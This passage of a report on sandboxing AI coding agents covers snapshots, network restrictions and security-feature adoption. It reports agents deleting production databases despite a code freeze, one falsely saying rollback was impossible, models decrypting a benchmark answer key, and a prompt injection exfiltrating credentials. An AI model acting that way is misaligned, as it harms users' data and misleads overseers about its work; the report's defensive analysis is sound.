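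None of these was a failure to restore the machine. In four cases, a child succeeded after its root had failed. In a follow-up on extract-elf, branching rescued 67% of failed roots, while fresh retries succeeded 38% of the time. On another task, branching rescued only 13% of failed roots.

#### The task with a database

Graviet and Shah also tested which kind of saved state helps. On extract-elf, agents that started from a saved Git diff or replayed commands succeeded in all four tries, while those that started from full snapshots often ran out of budget. Most of the useful progress was in the project's files, so saving the rest of the machine added little.

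They then built a task in which the progress was in a database outside the Git repository. They saved the environment partway through and gave each new agent 200,000 tokens to finish:

| Starting point | Solved |
|---|---|
| Original environment | 0 of 5 |
| Original environment plus saved source changes | 0 of 5 |
| Full snapshot | 4 of 5 |

The successful agents needed only 21,000 to 41,000 tokens. In the one failure, the snapshot had restored the database correctly, but the agent started the server and declared the task complete without applying the last database change.

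#### How far the results generalise

The sample is small, and the 25 tries aren't independent because they cover only five tasks. Still, retries won on all five, which would happen by luck only about 3% of the time if each method were equally likely to win a task. Graviet and Shah didn't claim to have found the best way to divide the budget or choose snapshots. They chose tasks of medium difficulty, most of them about files, and tested one cheap model. A stronger model might be less likely to build on an inherited mistake.

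The headline result is easier to believe because Daytona would presumably have preferred the opposite. The database result calls for more caution, because Graviet and Shah designed that task to need something that a Git diff doesn't save. It shows that full snapshots can determine the outcome, but not how often real projects have the same need.

Guo and colleagues got better results from searching in video games. An agent that could return to earlier points scored 15 times as high as an ordinary agent in Mario, and 1.4 times as high in Flappy Bird and in a simplified Minecraft. An agent with snapshots but no rollback also beat the ordinary agent, so some of the gain came from taking the snapshots, which may affect the game's timing. But the games avoid two of the problems that Graviet and Shah found. A game's state shows fairly clearly how well the player is doing, and the same agent continues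 after a rollback, with its memory of what went wrong.

This also helps explain why snapshots are more dependable for undoing damage than for searching. A developer who sees that a command deleted the test database already knows which snapshot to restore.

### What a snapshot can't reverse

Restoring the sandbox doesn't undo an agent's outside actions, such as sending an email, paying an invoice or deleting records in an external database. It can even make things worse. If an agent pays an invoice, crashes and resumes from a snapshot taken before the payment, it has no record of having paid and may pay again. Wu and colleagues produced a double payment like this in LangGraph.

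Changing when the agent records an action doesn't solve the problem. A crash can lead to a second payment if the agent pays before recording it, or to no payment if the agent records it first. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on payments, messages and changes to online resources, with a crash between the two steps, and recovery failed more than nine times out of ten in either order.

Some outside services can help. A payment service can give each payment a unique identifier and ignore repeated requests. Guo and colleagues' system puts a proxy between the agent and the database. The proxy saves a row's old values before they change, and a rollback writes them back. The proxy refuses any request it can't reverse. The system, including its snapshots and rollbacks, added 3% to the running time on 50 database tasks. It assumes that nobody else is changing the same data, and no similar rollback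 exists for an email that someone has already read.

Backups don't help if the agent can delete them too. In April 2026, an agent in Cursor deleted the production database of the startup PocketOS. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, kept the backups on the same storage volume as the database, and that one request could erase everything without confirmation. According to Tom's Hardware, Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, and changed its policies.

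### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, an online development platform. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database anyway. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

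SaaStr's account gives two reasons why the damage was possible. The app used the same database for development and for live data, and Lemkin hadn't realised this. Replit also had no way to enforce a code freeze, so the agent could ignore repeated instructions in capital letters.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, which was false. The Stack quotes Replit documentation from the time saying that a rollback also reversed database changes. SaaStr got its data back, but the agent's false claim nearly prevented the recovery. In a live app, even a successful rollback may erase whatever customers have entered since the database copy was made.

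SFist (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", offered Lemkin a refund and promised fixes. Replit separated development and production databases and made it easier to restore code, data and the agent's conversation together. It also gave the agent access to the rollback documentation and added a mode for planning without changing anything.

Separating the databases probably does the most to prevent a repeat. Replit's current documentation says the agent can't modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. The agent can still change the structure of the development database, for example by removing a column, and publishing the app applies that change to the production database. Replit warns the user about changes that could remove data, lets them test the app on a migrated copy, and waits for their approval.

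## Running agents with the network off

An agent with no network connection can't send emails or make payments, which restoring a snapshot can't undo. Working offline might also save time, because nothing on the internet can change the agent's libraries or test results partway through a task. But most of that saving comes from pinning the versions of a project's libraries, which a team can do with the network on.

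### Setup online, work offline

OpenAI originally built the cloud version of Codex around two phases. If the developer sent the broken date function there, the task might go like this:

1. OpenAI starts a container with a copy of the project. The developer's setup script runs with full internet access and installs the project's libraries. It can use secrets, such as a password for the company's private package registry.
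2. Codex removes the secrets and cuts the internet connection.
3. The agent edits the function and runs the tests, using only what is already in the container.
4. The tests turn out to need a date library that the setup script didn't install. The agent can't download it, so it writes its own date-handling code or reports the problem. If it reports the problem, the developer adds the library to the setup script and starts again.

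By the time the model starts reading text that an attacker might have written, the setup secrets are gone and it has no connection for sending code out. The libraries' install scripts are still a risk because they run during setup, with access to both the secrets and the internet. Codex also removes only what the developer has stored as a secret. Ordinary environment variables stay available to the agent (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex Cloud Environment Configuration*).

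### Asking first, allowlists and cached search

On a laptop, Codex's commands also start with no network, but the agent can ask the developer for a connection instead of letting a command fail. A developer who gets tired of these requests can change one setting to let every command connect. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, this opens the network completely unless the developer also turns on a proxy that checks addresses against an allowlist. The proxy also blocks connections to the developer's own machine by default, so a test that uses a local database may need an exception.

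NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* also recommends asking for approval before each connection, with a narrow allowlist to reduce the number of prompts. NVIDIA advises against remembering approvals, because an attacker could later exploit a permission granted for a good reason. This is sensible for security, but it means more prompts.

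OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes three starting points for an allowlist in Codex's cloud version: an empty list, a list of common sources of libraries, and the whole internet. The second option has 71 domains, including all of google.com and github.com. Willison (2025), in *Codex agent internet access*, worried that any of them might be used to send data out. Users can also limit the agent to request types that normally only fetch data. With this restriction, package downloads should still work, but a test that creates an order through an outside service would fail.

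Other cloud agents start with an allowlist instead of no network. GitHub lets Copilot's cloud agent download libraries by default, and adds a warning to the pull request if the firewall blocks any other traffic. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes a similar default for Claude Code. OpenAI says its newer Agents API, which lets companies build agents into their own products, leaves the network open unless the customer restricts it.

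| Cloud service | Network while the agent works, by default |
|---|---|
| Codex, as originally designed | Off |
| GitHub Copilot | Allowlist that permits library downloads |
| Claude Code | Allowlist that permits library downloads |
| OpenAI Agents API | Open |

Allowlists need upkeep. In the Agents API, each entry must be an exact host name, and if a download redirects to another server, that server needs its own entry. OpenAI says finding the right domains for Codex may take some trial and error. Anthropic recommends an allowlist for agents on its own platform unless they must reach sites the developer can't list in advance.

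Cached web search lets an agent look things up online while the commands it runs stay offline. The model sends a query to OpenAI's search tool, which returns text from a stored index of web pages. The agent can read a library's documentation but can't download the library. The stored page may also predate the version the project uses. *Indexed Web Search* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an intermediate setting that searches the live web but opens only pages that OpenAI's server approves.

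### What fixing versions does without cutting the network

Suppose a project is set to install the newest version of its date library. If the library's maintainers publish a faulty release on Tuesday, tests that passed on Monday may fail even though nobody changed the project. The usual remedy is pinning, which means naming the exact version to install. Many package managers record these versions in a lockfile, and an agent can install from it with the network on.

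A setup script may download the newest version of each package, so cutting the network afterward doesn't pin the versions. In Vaughan's example, a script installs Python without naming a version, so a saved container may have one version while a fresh container gets another. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* describes a service that installs packages before the agent starts and saves them for later sessions, but uses the latest versions unless the developer pins them.

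| | Network on during the task | Network off during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Versions not pinned | The libraries can change whenever the agent installs something | The libraries stay the same during the task but can change at the next setup |
| Versions pinned | The libraries stay the same, but the agent may use other things online | The libraries stay the same, and anything else the task needs must already be in the container |

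Comparing the two cells in the bottom row shows what cutting the network adds. A project with pinned libraries may still have a test that calls a currency-exchange service, or a build script that downloads a data file. With the network on, developers may not notice this dependency until the service goes down or the file changes. With it off, the test or build fails the first time it runs, and the developer finds the dependency. Terminal-Bench's nine broken tasks had fixed images but still depended on changing online content.

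The developer can replace the currency service with a mock, a small piece of code that returns prepared answers. Tests with mocks are usually faster and don't fail during outages. But if the real service changes its format, the tests will keep passing while the product breaks.

### Evidence from offline builds

Some software distributors adopted offline builds long before coding agents existed. Debian, a Linux distribution, forbids packages in its main archive from using the network while they build, except to contact services on the same machine. The package manager Nix normally builds packages offline on Linux, but it allows downloads whose contents must match a cryptographic hash that the package's author specified in advance. Bazel, Google's build tool, can block network access during a build but allows it by default.

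Nix's method resembles Codex's two phases, but Nix also rejects any file that has changed since the author recorded its hash. A Codex setup script can accept a changed file without anyone noticing, unless its package manager does a similar check.

*Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale? Yes* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025) measured how well Nix's approach works by rebuilding 709,816 packages from versions of the Nix collection dating from 2017 to 2023 and comparing the results with the originals. More than 99% of the packages still built. Between 69% and 91% were bit-for-bit identical, depending on the version of the collection, and the share tended to be higher for newer versions.

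Even in the best case, about 9% of packages came out different despite fixed inputs and no network. About 15% of the mismatches came from build dates stored in the finished files, which neither pinning nor cutting the network would prevent. Most developers need the project to build and the tests to produce the same results, but don't need identical files, so the 99% figure is more relevant to them.

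This is good evidence that fixed inputs and offline builds work well together. It doesn't show how much the network restriction contributes, because the study had no comparison group with the same fixed inputs and an open network. Nix's hashes probably account for much of the result, since they stop an input from changing unnoticed.

### Keeping the answers out of reach

The benefit of turning the network off is clearer for benchmarks. Many coding benchmarks use real bugs that have already been fixed in public, and an agent with internet access can look up the fix. An offline agent has to work it out, unless the files it receives contain the answer. Anthropic has seen Claude models search a project's Git history for the answers to a coding test. In another case, a model identified the benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key.

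Turning off the network for commands may not stop an agent from looking up the answers to a benchmark, because the search tool is separate. Codex uses cached search by default, and a cached copy of an answer is as useful to the agent as a live one, so anyone running a benchmark with Codex must disable search too. A model may also remember a fix from its training data, which no network setting can prevent.

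Answers need to stay hidden only in benchmarks and training. If a developer asks an agent to fix a bug and the agent finds that the library's maintainers fixed it last week, the agent has done well.

It is hard to use benchmark scores to measure how much performance agents lose by working offline. Cursor restricted network access and removed the Git history on SWE-bench Pro, which lowered one Claude model's score by 14 points. Much of that drop came from preventing the agent from copying answers, and the effect of the network restriction alone is unknown. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of ordinary programming work that changes only the network setting. A company could run one by giving the same agent unpublished tasks with the same pinned libraries, once offline, once with an allowlist and once with an open network.

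### What goes wrong offline

Without such a comparison, the best evidence of how much the restrictions hurt productivity comes from OpenAI staff and user complaints. Trębacz and colleagues describe the actions that need approval in Codex's default mode as "often mundane network calls or simple python scripts". They say the delays greatly reduce productivity and the restrictions often make long background sessions impossible.

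People also respond to the delays by weakening the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that frustrated users switch to full access. They also found that a sizable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. Since a Python script can do almost anything, that rule removes most of the protection. One person's settings always allowed the agent to start a second Codex in bypass mode.

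Package downloads are an obvious problem. An example log in GitHub's *Network Configuration Guide* lists five blocked requests, three to the main JavaScript package registry and two to the Python one. The log is only an illustration, but GitHub presumably chose a common problem.

Posts on OpenAI's developer forum give examples of other failures:

- In *Codex internet access not working*, a user's tests can't reach a stock-trading service. Another user reports the same error even with internet access on. One reply explains that some programs need to use Codex's proxy explicitly.
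- In *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a user's program calls AI models while it runs. It needs its API keys throughout the task, but Codex removes secrets after setup.
- In *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a user tries to download libraries from private repositories during setup, as the design requires, but the secrets don't work there either.
- In *How to properly utilize Codex VM cache*, a user reports that a change of a few lines takes 15 minutes because setup often takes 13 or more.

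People usually post on a forum when they have a problem, so we can't infer from these posts how common the failures are. The last post is also partly about slow caching, and a container with internet access would still need much of the same setup. But an offline agent needs everything that might be useful installed in advance because, unlike an agent with access, it can't install something when a task requires it.

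### From no internet to private networks

OpenAI launched the cloud version of Codex on 16 May 2025 with no way to turn on internet access during a task. *Introducing Codex* (OpenAI, 2025) presented this as a security measure. On 3 June, OpenAI added optional internet access, off by default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said there were "complex tradeoffs" and told people to read about the risks.

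McKay says in *OpenAI's Codex Gets a Major Upgrade* that developers had been asking for the feature. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Codex Agent Codes, Fixes Bugs, and Writes Tests for ‘Legitimate Tasks’*, the reasons OpenAI gave for it were installing libraries, upgrading packages and running tests that need outside resources. These are routine programming tasks, which suggests that the offline design was getting in the way.

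OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (September 2025) reported that reusing saved containers instead of preparing each one from scratch had cut the median completion time of cloud tasks by 90%. This is the largest time saving OpenAI has reported for the cloud version's environment. Saved containers work just as well with the network on, so the time saving shouldn't be attributed to the offline default.

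In January 2026, OpenAI enabled web search by default in Codex's local version, using the cached index. In early September, the cloud version still cut off internet access after setup unless the user chose otherwise, according to *智能体互联网访问*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's page on internet access.

OpenAI relaunched the cloud version at the end of that month with reusable environments. CodeReport Global's *OpenAI Codex Cloud* (2026) lists network options that include access to package managers only and access to a custom set of domains, but it doesn't name the default. A program now receives a placeholder instead of the real secret, and a proxy outside the program fills in the secret when a request goes to an approved site. This solves much of the problem with API keys, because the program can use a key throughout the task without holding it.

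The relaunched version can also connect to a company's private network through software from Tailscale, so an agent can use internal services and test servers. Tailscale notes that Codex could reach nearly everything on the network by default, and recommends limiting that access. In less than 17 months, Codex's cloud version went from having no outside connections during a task to having optional access to a company's internal systems.

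OpenAI kept the internet off by default for more than a year even though developers wanted access, which suggests that it took the risks seriously. It justifies the default by citing prompt injection, stolen code and secrets, malicious or vulnerable software, and licensing problems, and doesn't claim that working offline makes developers more productive.

### Does working offline save time?

Cutting the network must prevent roughly one fault every 10 weeks to make up for the time spent approving network calls. This assumes that half of the 720 boundary crossings in OpenAI's snapshot were network calls, and that the snapshot represents four weeks of one developer's work, as in the earlier estimate. At 8 seconds each, approving those 360 calls takes 48 minutes, or 12 minutes a week. It also assumes that each fault caused by a changed download or an unavailable service wastes two hours.

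A team that doesn't pin its libraries might see that many faults, but pinning would prevent a lot of them without any prompts. Cutting the network helps only with the faults that pinning misses, and one of those every 10 weeks seems high for most projects.

An automated reviewer would remove nearly all of the 12 minutes, but also most of the benefit. OpenAI's reviewer approves about 99% of requests, so an agent that requests the newest version of a library will usually get it, as it would from a person who approves nearly every prompt. Asking before each connection can stop some attacks, but making results repeatable requires keeping the network off.

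In the cloud, developers lose time to failed tasks instead of prompts. If a developer takes 10 minutes to notice a missing library, add it to the setup script and restart the task, the offline rule breaks even on time when it prevents one two-hour fault for every 12 such failures.

The best counterargument is that network limits make it safer to skip permission prompts, so some of the time saved by having fewer prompts is due to those limits. But an allowlist can serve much the same purpose as turning the network off. Cursor's sandbox permits package registries and common developer sites by default, and its users still get fewer interruptions.

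For everyday programming, turning the network off probably has the weakest productivity case of the measures examined so far. Pinning and saved containers provide its main productivity benefits with fewer failures. Turning the network off is much more clearly useful for safety. In an internal test at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that told it to send out the employee's cloud credentials, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that the only dependable defences were blocking the upload and keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach.

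Turning the network off hinders an agent least when everything a task needs is already in the project. At launch, OpenAI's engineers mostly used Codex for repetitive jobs such as refactoring, renaming and writing tests, which can often run offline. Keeping benchmarks and training runs offline also makes sense, because an agent that finds the answer online spoils the result.

An agent working offline can't do tasks that depend on something outside the container, such as connecting a program to a payment service, testing against a company's staging server or trying an unfamiliar library. It also can't upgrade a library if the new version isn't in the container. A short allowlist is often enough for upgrades and tests against known services. Open-ended research is harder because nobody can list the useful sites in advance.

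## Software security features with and without a second benefit

Turning off an agent's network access protects the user but rarely saves them time, whereas a sandbox that replaces manual permission prompts can do both. Ordinary software security features differ in the same way, and many are old enough that there are records of who adopted them. Bundled security features give the user another benefit, such as faster sign-in, while pure security features only lower the user's risk. If a second benefit makes people more likely to adopt a safeguard, bundled features should have spread further than pure ones that protect against similar threats.

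Sandboxing, signing in, private messaging and storing passwords each allow a rough comparison between a security feature with a second benefit and one without. Google's use of the programming language Rust has no similar counterpart to compare it with, but Google did measure its second benefit.

### Hand-written sandboxes and Docker

On Linux, a developer can make a program sandbox itself with seccomp, a kernel feature from 2005 that restricts the program to the system calls the developer lists. A system call is a request to the kernel, for example to open a file or a network connection. An attacker who takes over the program is limited to the same list. The developer gets no other benefit from this work, because the program does what it did before. It may also crash if the list leaves out a call it needs.

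*Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2024) measured how many developers use sandboxing features. Between April and August 2023, Alhindi and Hallett searched the source code of almost every package in four open-source operating systems for seccomp and Landlock on Linux, Capsicum on FreeBSD, and Pledge and Unveil on OpenBSD.

| Operating system | Packages examined | Use a sandbox directly | Depend on a package that does |
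|---|---|---|---|
| Debian | 59,893 | 0.68% | 17% |
| Fedora | 63,706 | 0.62% | 37% |
| OpenBSD | 7,700 | 1.48% | 25% |
| FreeBSD | 30,763 | 0.14% | 45% |

The last column overstates adoption, because it counts a package even if the package uses the sandboxed software for one minor task. The column before it understates how many people are protected, because it gives an obscure tool the same weight as a web browser. *Playing in the Sandbox* (2025) lists Chrome, Firefox and the remote-login tool OpenSSH among the programs that use seccomp, so a few packages protect a great many people. Landlock, which Cursor now uses, appeared only in tests and a sample program in 2023.

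Writing the rules takes effort. For gmid, a small server for an alternative to the web, the seccomp sandbox needed 549 lines of code, compared with 96 for Pledge and Unveil and 28 for Capsicum. The developer also had to split the program in two, because the scripts it starts would otherwise have inherited limits that kept them from running.

Docker bundles a security feature with portability. Developers mostly use it for the portability, since a container that works on a laptop should also work on a server. But Docker also applies a seccomp filter to every container by default, so even developers who have never heard of seccomp get a filter without writing any rules. The people who build container tools write the seccomp code once for everybody. For example, Alhindi and Hallett found hundreds of lines of it in crun, a program that starts containers.

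Docker's filter gives less protection than a hand-written filter can, because it has to permit whatever an ordinary program might need. By contrast, the network tool arping uses its own seccomp filter to limit itself to nine system calls. Adoption of the two is also hard to compare, because Docker's users are most naturally counted by developer or company, not by package. Docker has clearly reached far more developers than hand-written filters have, but few of them can have chosen it for its filter.

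OpenBSD is some evidence against the idea that safeguards need a second benefit to be adopted. Just after a clean installation boots, 33 of its 36 running processes use Pledge or Unveil, which are purely security features, compared with 5 of 120 on Debian. OpenBSD's developers put security first and write the base system themselves, so they could decide to use these features throughout it. Pledge is also much simpler to use than seccomp, but simplicity can't fully explain the difference, because only 1.48% of third-party packages for OpenBSD use these features directly.

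### Two-factor codes and passkeys

Many websites let users add a second step after the password, usually a short code from a text message or an app, so that a thief who has only the password can't get in. When the code is optional, it is close to a pure security feature, because it slows every sign-in and its only benefit is a lower chance of losing the account. A thief can still get around it by collecting the code through a fake website and immediately using it on the real one.

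A passkey replaces the password instead of adding to it:

1. When the user creates a passkey, their device generates two linked keys. It keeps the private key and gives the website the public one.
2. At the next sign-in, the website sends the device a random challenge.
3. The user unlocks the device with a PIN, fingerprint or face scan, and the device signs the challenge with the private key.
4. The website checks the signature against the public key and lets the user in.

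A device uses a passkey only on the website it belongs to, so a fake site gets nothing. A thief who breaks into the real site finds only public keys, which can't be used to sign in.

Passkeys also save time. The FIDO Alliance's *Passkey Index* (October 2025) combines figures from nine companies that had offered passkeys for one to three years, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and TikTok. All nine belong to the alliance, the industry group behind the passkey standards.

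| | Passkeys | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Successful sign-ins | 93% | 63% |
| Average time | 8.5 seconds | 31.2 seconds |

If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one and users retry until they succeed, signing in takes about 9 seconds with a passkey and 50 seconds with the other methods. Someone who signs in twice a day would save around 8 hours a year, far more than the minute or so that setup takes.

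Most people probably save less. The 31.2-second figure is for "other methods", which the FIDO Alliance announcement of the Index describes as email verification, text-message codes and signing in through another service. The Index gives no separate time for a password that the browser fills in, which could be about as quick as a passkey. As with bypass mode, the saving depends on the baseline. A passkey saves a lot of time for someone who would otherwise wait for a code, and little or none for someone whose browser already fills in the password. People with passkeys may also have newer phones or be more practised at signing in.

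The website's operator gets its own second benefit from passkeys, because it pays for text messages and answers calls from people who can't sign in. The Index says passkeys cut sign-in problems at the help desk by "up to" 81%. The announcement leaves out "up to", which makes the best result sound typical.

Passkey use is growing, but how widespread it looks depends on what is counted:

- At the nine companies in 2025, 93% of accounts could have had a passkey, 36% did, and passkeys made up 26% of sign-ins.
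- The FIDO Alliance (2026) surveyed 11,000 people in ten countries in April 2026. It found that 75% had enabled a passkey on at least one account and 49% used them regularly when available. The alliance estimates that 5 billion passkeys are in use.
- Dashlane, which sells a password manager, analysed its customers' sign-ins from July 2025 to June 2026. According to Muncaster (2026), in *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow*, 57% of them stored at least one passkey, up from 40% a year earlier. Passkeys made up 28% of their logins at Google, 18% at PayPal, 17% at Amazon and 8% at eBay.

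Dashlane's customers chose to install a security tool, so they may be keener than most people to try passkeys. But the tool already fills in their passwords, so passkeys save them less time.

None of these sources reports how many accounts use optional codes, so they can't show that passkeys have spread further than codes. They do show that a second benefit doesn't guarantee quick adoption. Passkeys are both safer and faster, but after several years they still handle only a minority of sign-ins at some of the largest websites. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey by the security companies Yubico and Okta in which 87% of security professionals knew about passkeys, but 43% still used passwords to log in to work. Their employers may not have given them a choice.

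The surveys also don't show which benefit attracted the people who switched. In a 2025 FIDO survey described in BetaNews' *Research confirms consumers are turning to passkeys to protect their accounts*, 53% of consumers considered passkeys more secure than passwords and 54% considered them more convenient. In 2026, 47% of organisations that had deployed passkeys reported more confidence in their security and 45% reported faster logins.

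### PGP email and WhatsApp

PGP, first released in 1991, encrypts email so that only the recipient can read it, but both people have to install software and manage keys. In a well-known early test, only a third of participants managed to sign and encrypt an email correctly. WhatsApp also encrypts messages end to end, so even the company that runs it cannot read them. It added this encryption through an update in 2016, and about a billion people received it with almost no visible change to the app.

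WhatsApp made encryption easy partly by giving up some security. Its server tells each phone which keys belong to which contacts, so users have to trust the server unless they check the keys themselves. PGP users can avoid relying on one company to match keys to contacts, but they have to do more of the work themselves.

Abu-Salma, Danilova and colleagues interviewed 60 people in the UK, 40 of them students, to find out why people choose a messenger (*Obstacles to the Adoption of Secure Communication Tools*, 2017). Almost all of them used WhatsApp, and none used a PGP tool. Fifty said the tools they used most were the ones most of their contacts used. Cost and the quality of calls and messages each mattered to 47. The sensitivity of what they were sending had little influence on their choice.

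WhatsApp's encryption gave users only security, so it isn't strong evidence for bundling. Users had already chosen the app because their friends were on it, and the encryption arrived later. The example suggests that a safeguard can reach a billion people if a company adds it to something they already use. It doesn't show that people adopt safeguards that save them time.

Telegram allows a closer comparison because one app offers both kinds of chat. Its ordinary chats are encrypted only between the phone and Telegram's servers, while its optional Secret Chat mode is end-to-end encrypted. Abu-Salma and colleagues found that participants with Telegram didn't use Secret Chat for their one-to-one conversations, because switching was a nuisance or they forgot. One participant, however, sent two digits of a bank PIN through Secret Chat and the other two through an ordinary chat, believing that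 nobody could connect them.

Secret Chat also lacked group conversations, so some people may have avoided it for that reason rather than because of the extra effort. Twenty participants thought Telegram was safer than WhatsApp but still used WhatsApp because Telegram didn't offer calls at the time.

By 2018, people already had encrypted messengers but were still sending sensitive information through less secure channels. *Exploring User Mental Models of End-to-End Encrypted Communication Tools* (Abu-Salma, Redmiles and colleagues, 2018) suggested that adoption might no longer be the main problem.

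### Built-in and separate password managers

A password manager can create a different random password for every account, so a thief who steals one can't use it elsewhere. It also remembers the passwords and fills them in, which is convenient even for someone who doesn't care about theft. Browsers and phones have built-in password managers, and companies such as 1Password and LastPass sell separate ones. Both kinds offer security and convenience, so the comparison here is between people who came for convenience and people who came for security, rather than between features with and without a second benefit.

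Pearman, Zhang and colleagues (2019) interviewed 30 people in Pittsburgh for *Why people (don’t) use password managers effectively*. Twelve mainly used a built-in password manager, seven mainly used a separate one, and nine used no password tool. The other two had unusual methods.

| | Built-in manager (12 people) | Separate manager (7 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned security as a reason for adopting it | 0 | 5 |
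| Used randomly generated passwords | 1 | 7 |

Most people who used their browser's built-in password manager started because the browser offered to save a password. Nine remembered seeing the prompt, and seven of them accepted it quickly. Six mentioned convenience. About half still reused one password heavily across their accounts, so the browser saved them time but gave them very little protection, because a thief who stole that password could still use it on many sites.

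Cornes and Sandler's joint-production model would predict this, because saving a password is useful straight away, while replacing it with a random one is extra work.

The one user of a built-in password manager who used random passwords had changed her habits after someone broke into her email and a shop account. Until then she had assumed it wouldn't happen to her. A user of a separate password manager, who worked in public health, explained why prevention feels unrewarding: "if I don't get hacked, I don't have a party". Both accounts help explain why people may treat A as zero.

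The two groups differed in other ways. Five of the seven people with separate managers had technical jobs, and Pearman and colleagues had trouble finding non-technical users to interview. Built-in managers are free and already installed, while most interviewees without a separate manager were unwilling to pay for one. The researchers deliberately recruited people with different habits and don't claim that their results generalise statistically, so the group sizes of 12 and 7 can't be used to tell which kind of manager is more popular.

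A larger survey supports the finding on reuse. Mayer, Munyendo and colleagues questioned 277 staff and students at a US university for *Why Users (Don't) Use Password Managers at a Large Educational Institution*. Of these, 77% used some kind of password manager, and people with separate managers were significantly less likely to reuse passwords than people with browser-based ones. University staff and students probably use password managers more than the general public does, but the difference in reuse makes it less likely that Pearman's seven careful users were a fluke.

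### Rust in Android

Android contains a lot of code in C and C++, languages that let a program read or write the wrong part of its memory by mistake. Attackers can often exploit these errors to take control of a device. Rust is a language for the same low-level work, but its compiler rejects most programs that contain such errors. Developers can switch off some of the checks in blocks marked "unsafe", which make up about 4% of Android's Rust code.

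Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, November 2025) reported that they had dropped below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. Rust can't account for the whole decline, because Google's developers added very little Rust to Android before 2023.

Google also estimates that its Rust code has over 1,000 times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities per line than its C and C++ code. The C and C++ code has about 1,000 per million lines. The Rust code had one in roughly 5 million lines, or 0.2 per million, and Google fixed it before release. These rates give a ratio of 5,000, so "over 1,000" leaves some room for error. With only one flaw to count, the true Rust rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1 per million lines, which would still make the ratio about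 900. A more serious problem is that most of the Rust code is new, so people have had less time to find its flaws. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but the difference is far too large for the code's newness to explain all of it.

#### The second benefit

Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size by Google's own Android developers, many of whom write both languages:

| Measure | Rust compared with C++ |
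|---|---|
| Revisions before a change is accepted | About 20% fewer |
| Time in code review | About 25% less |
| Rollbacks of medium and large changes | About a quarter as many |

A rollback withdraws a change already made to the code, usually because the change broke something. Vander Stoep considers the fall in rollbacks the most important productivity gain, because a rollback can hold up other teams and lead to an investigation.

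Both benefits could have the same cause. The compiler finds mistakes before a reviewer sees the code, so the reviewer has fewer problems to point out and fewer faults reach the product. Google engineers surveyed in 2022 had already said that they considered Rust code easier to review and more likely to be correct.

Google published ratios but no hours or rollback rates, so we can't calculate the productivity return, G. As an invented example of how much the missing data matters, suppose a developer submits 5 changes a week, each change takes 2 hours of review and rework, and each rollback wastes 10 hours.

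| Rollback rate in C++ | Review time saved per week | Rollback time saved per week | Weeks to recover 160 hours of learning Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 40 |
| 0.4% | 2.5 hours | 0.15 hours | 60 |

The ratio between the languages is the same in both rows. If rollbacks are rare to begin with, cutting them to a quarter saves little time. The review saving is uncertain too, because a change can spend days "in review" while nobody looks at it. If Google measured mostly waiting time, developers save fewer working hours than the table suggests.

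The comparison is also observational. Teams may have chosen Rust for new, self-contained components, where changes are less likely to break something than in old C++ code. Developers who volunteer to learn a new language may also be more careful than average. Comparing changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. Google might get its best evidence by comparing Rust and C++ changes made by the same developer in components of similar age.

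#### Which benefit came first

Google adopted Rust for security, and Vander Stoep calls its effect on software delivery "the biggest surprise", so the second benefit can't explain why Google started. In the break-even formula, Google went ahead because A was large enough on its own. Google bears much more of the loss from Android's vulnerabilities than an individual developer would, because it has to fix them and a bad one damages its reputation.

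The second benefit could have helped Rust spread within Google afterwards. Net additions of Rust code were tiny until 2022, grew in 2023, roughly matched C++ in 2024 and slightly passed it in the first nine months of 2025. Engineers had noticed by 2022 that Rust code was easier to review, so the timing is consistent with this explanation. But Rust could also have grown this way because Google was pursuing a security plan and had by then trained enough people to carry it out.

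Like Dow Chemical, Google took on a cost for another reason and found a saving it hadn't looked for. If sandboxes for agents work the same way, some teams will discover the productivity gain only after installing one for safety, and a developer who demands proof of a time saving first might never discover it.

### Why these cases can't prove that the second benefit caused adoption

In every comparison, a safeguard that came with something else people wanted reached a lot of users. But the second benefit didn't always come from the safeguard:

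| Case | What provides the second benefit | Who turns the safeguard on |
|---|---|---|
| Docker | Packaging software in containers, with or without a filter | Docker |
| Passkeys | The passkey itself | Usually the account holder |
| WhatsApp | The messenger, with or without encryption | WhatsApp |
| Built-in password manager | Saving and filling in passwords, whether or not they are random | The user, who often doesn't |
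| Rust | The same compiler checks that prevent the flaws | Google |

Passkeys and Rust are the only examples in which the security mechanism itself saves people time. Passkeys are still a minority of sign-ins at the websites with published figures, and Google chose Rust before it knew about the time savings. WhatsApp and Docker have the most impressive adoption figures, but in both cases a company added a safeguard to a product people wanted for other reasons. Those figures are much better evidence that safeguards get adopted when they are built into popular products than that users seek out safeguards with a second benefit.

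Agent sandboxes include both kinds. Snapshots have a second benefit because the same mechanism can resume interrupted work. Codex's sandbox is more like WhatsApp's encryption. It is on by default, so people get it because they wanted a coding agent.

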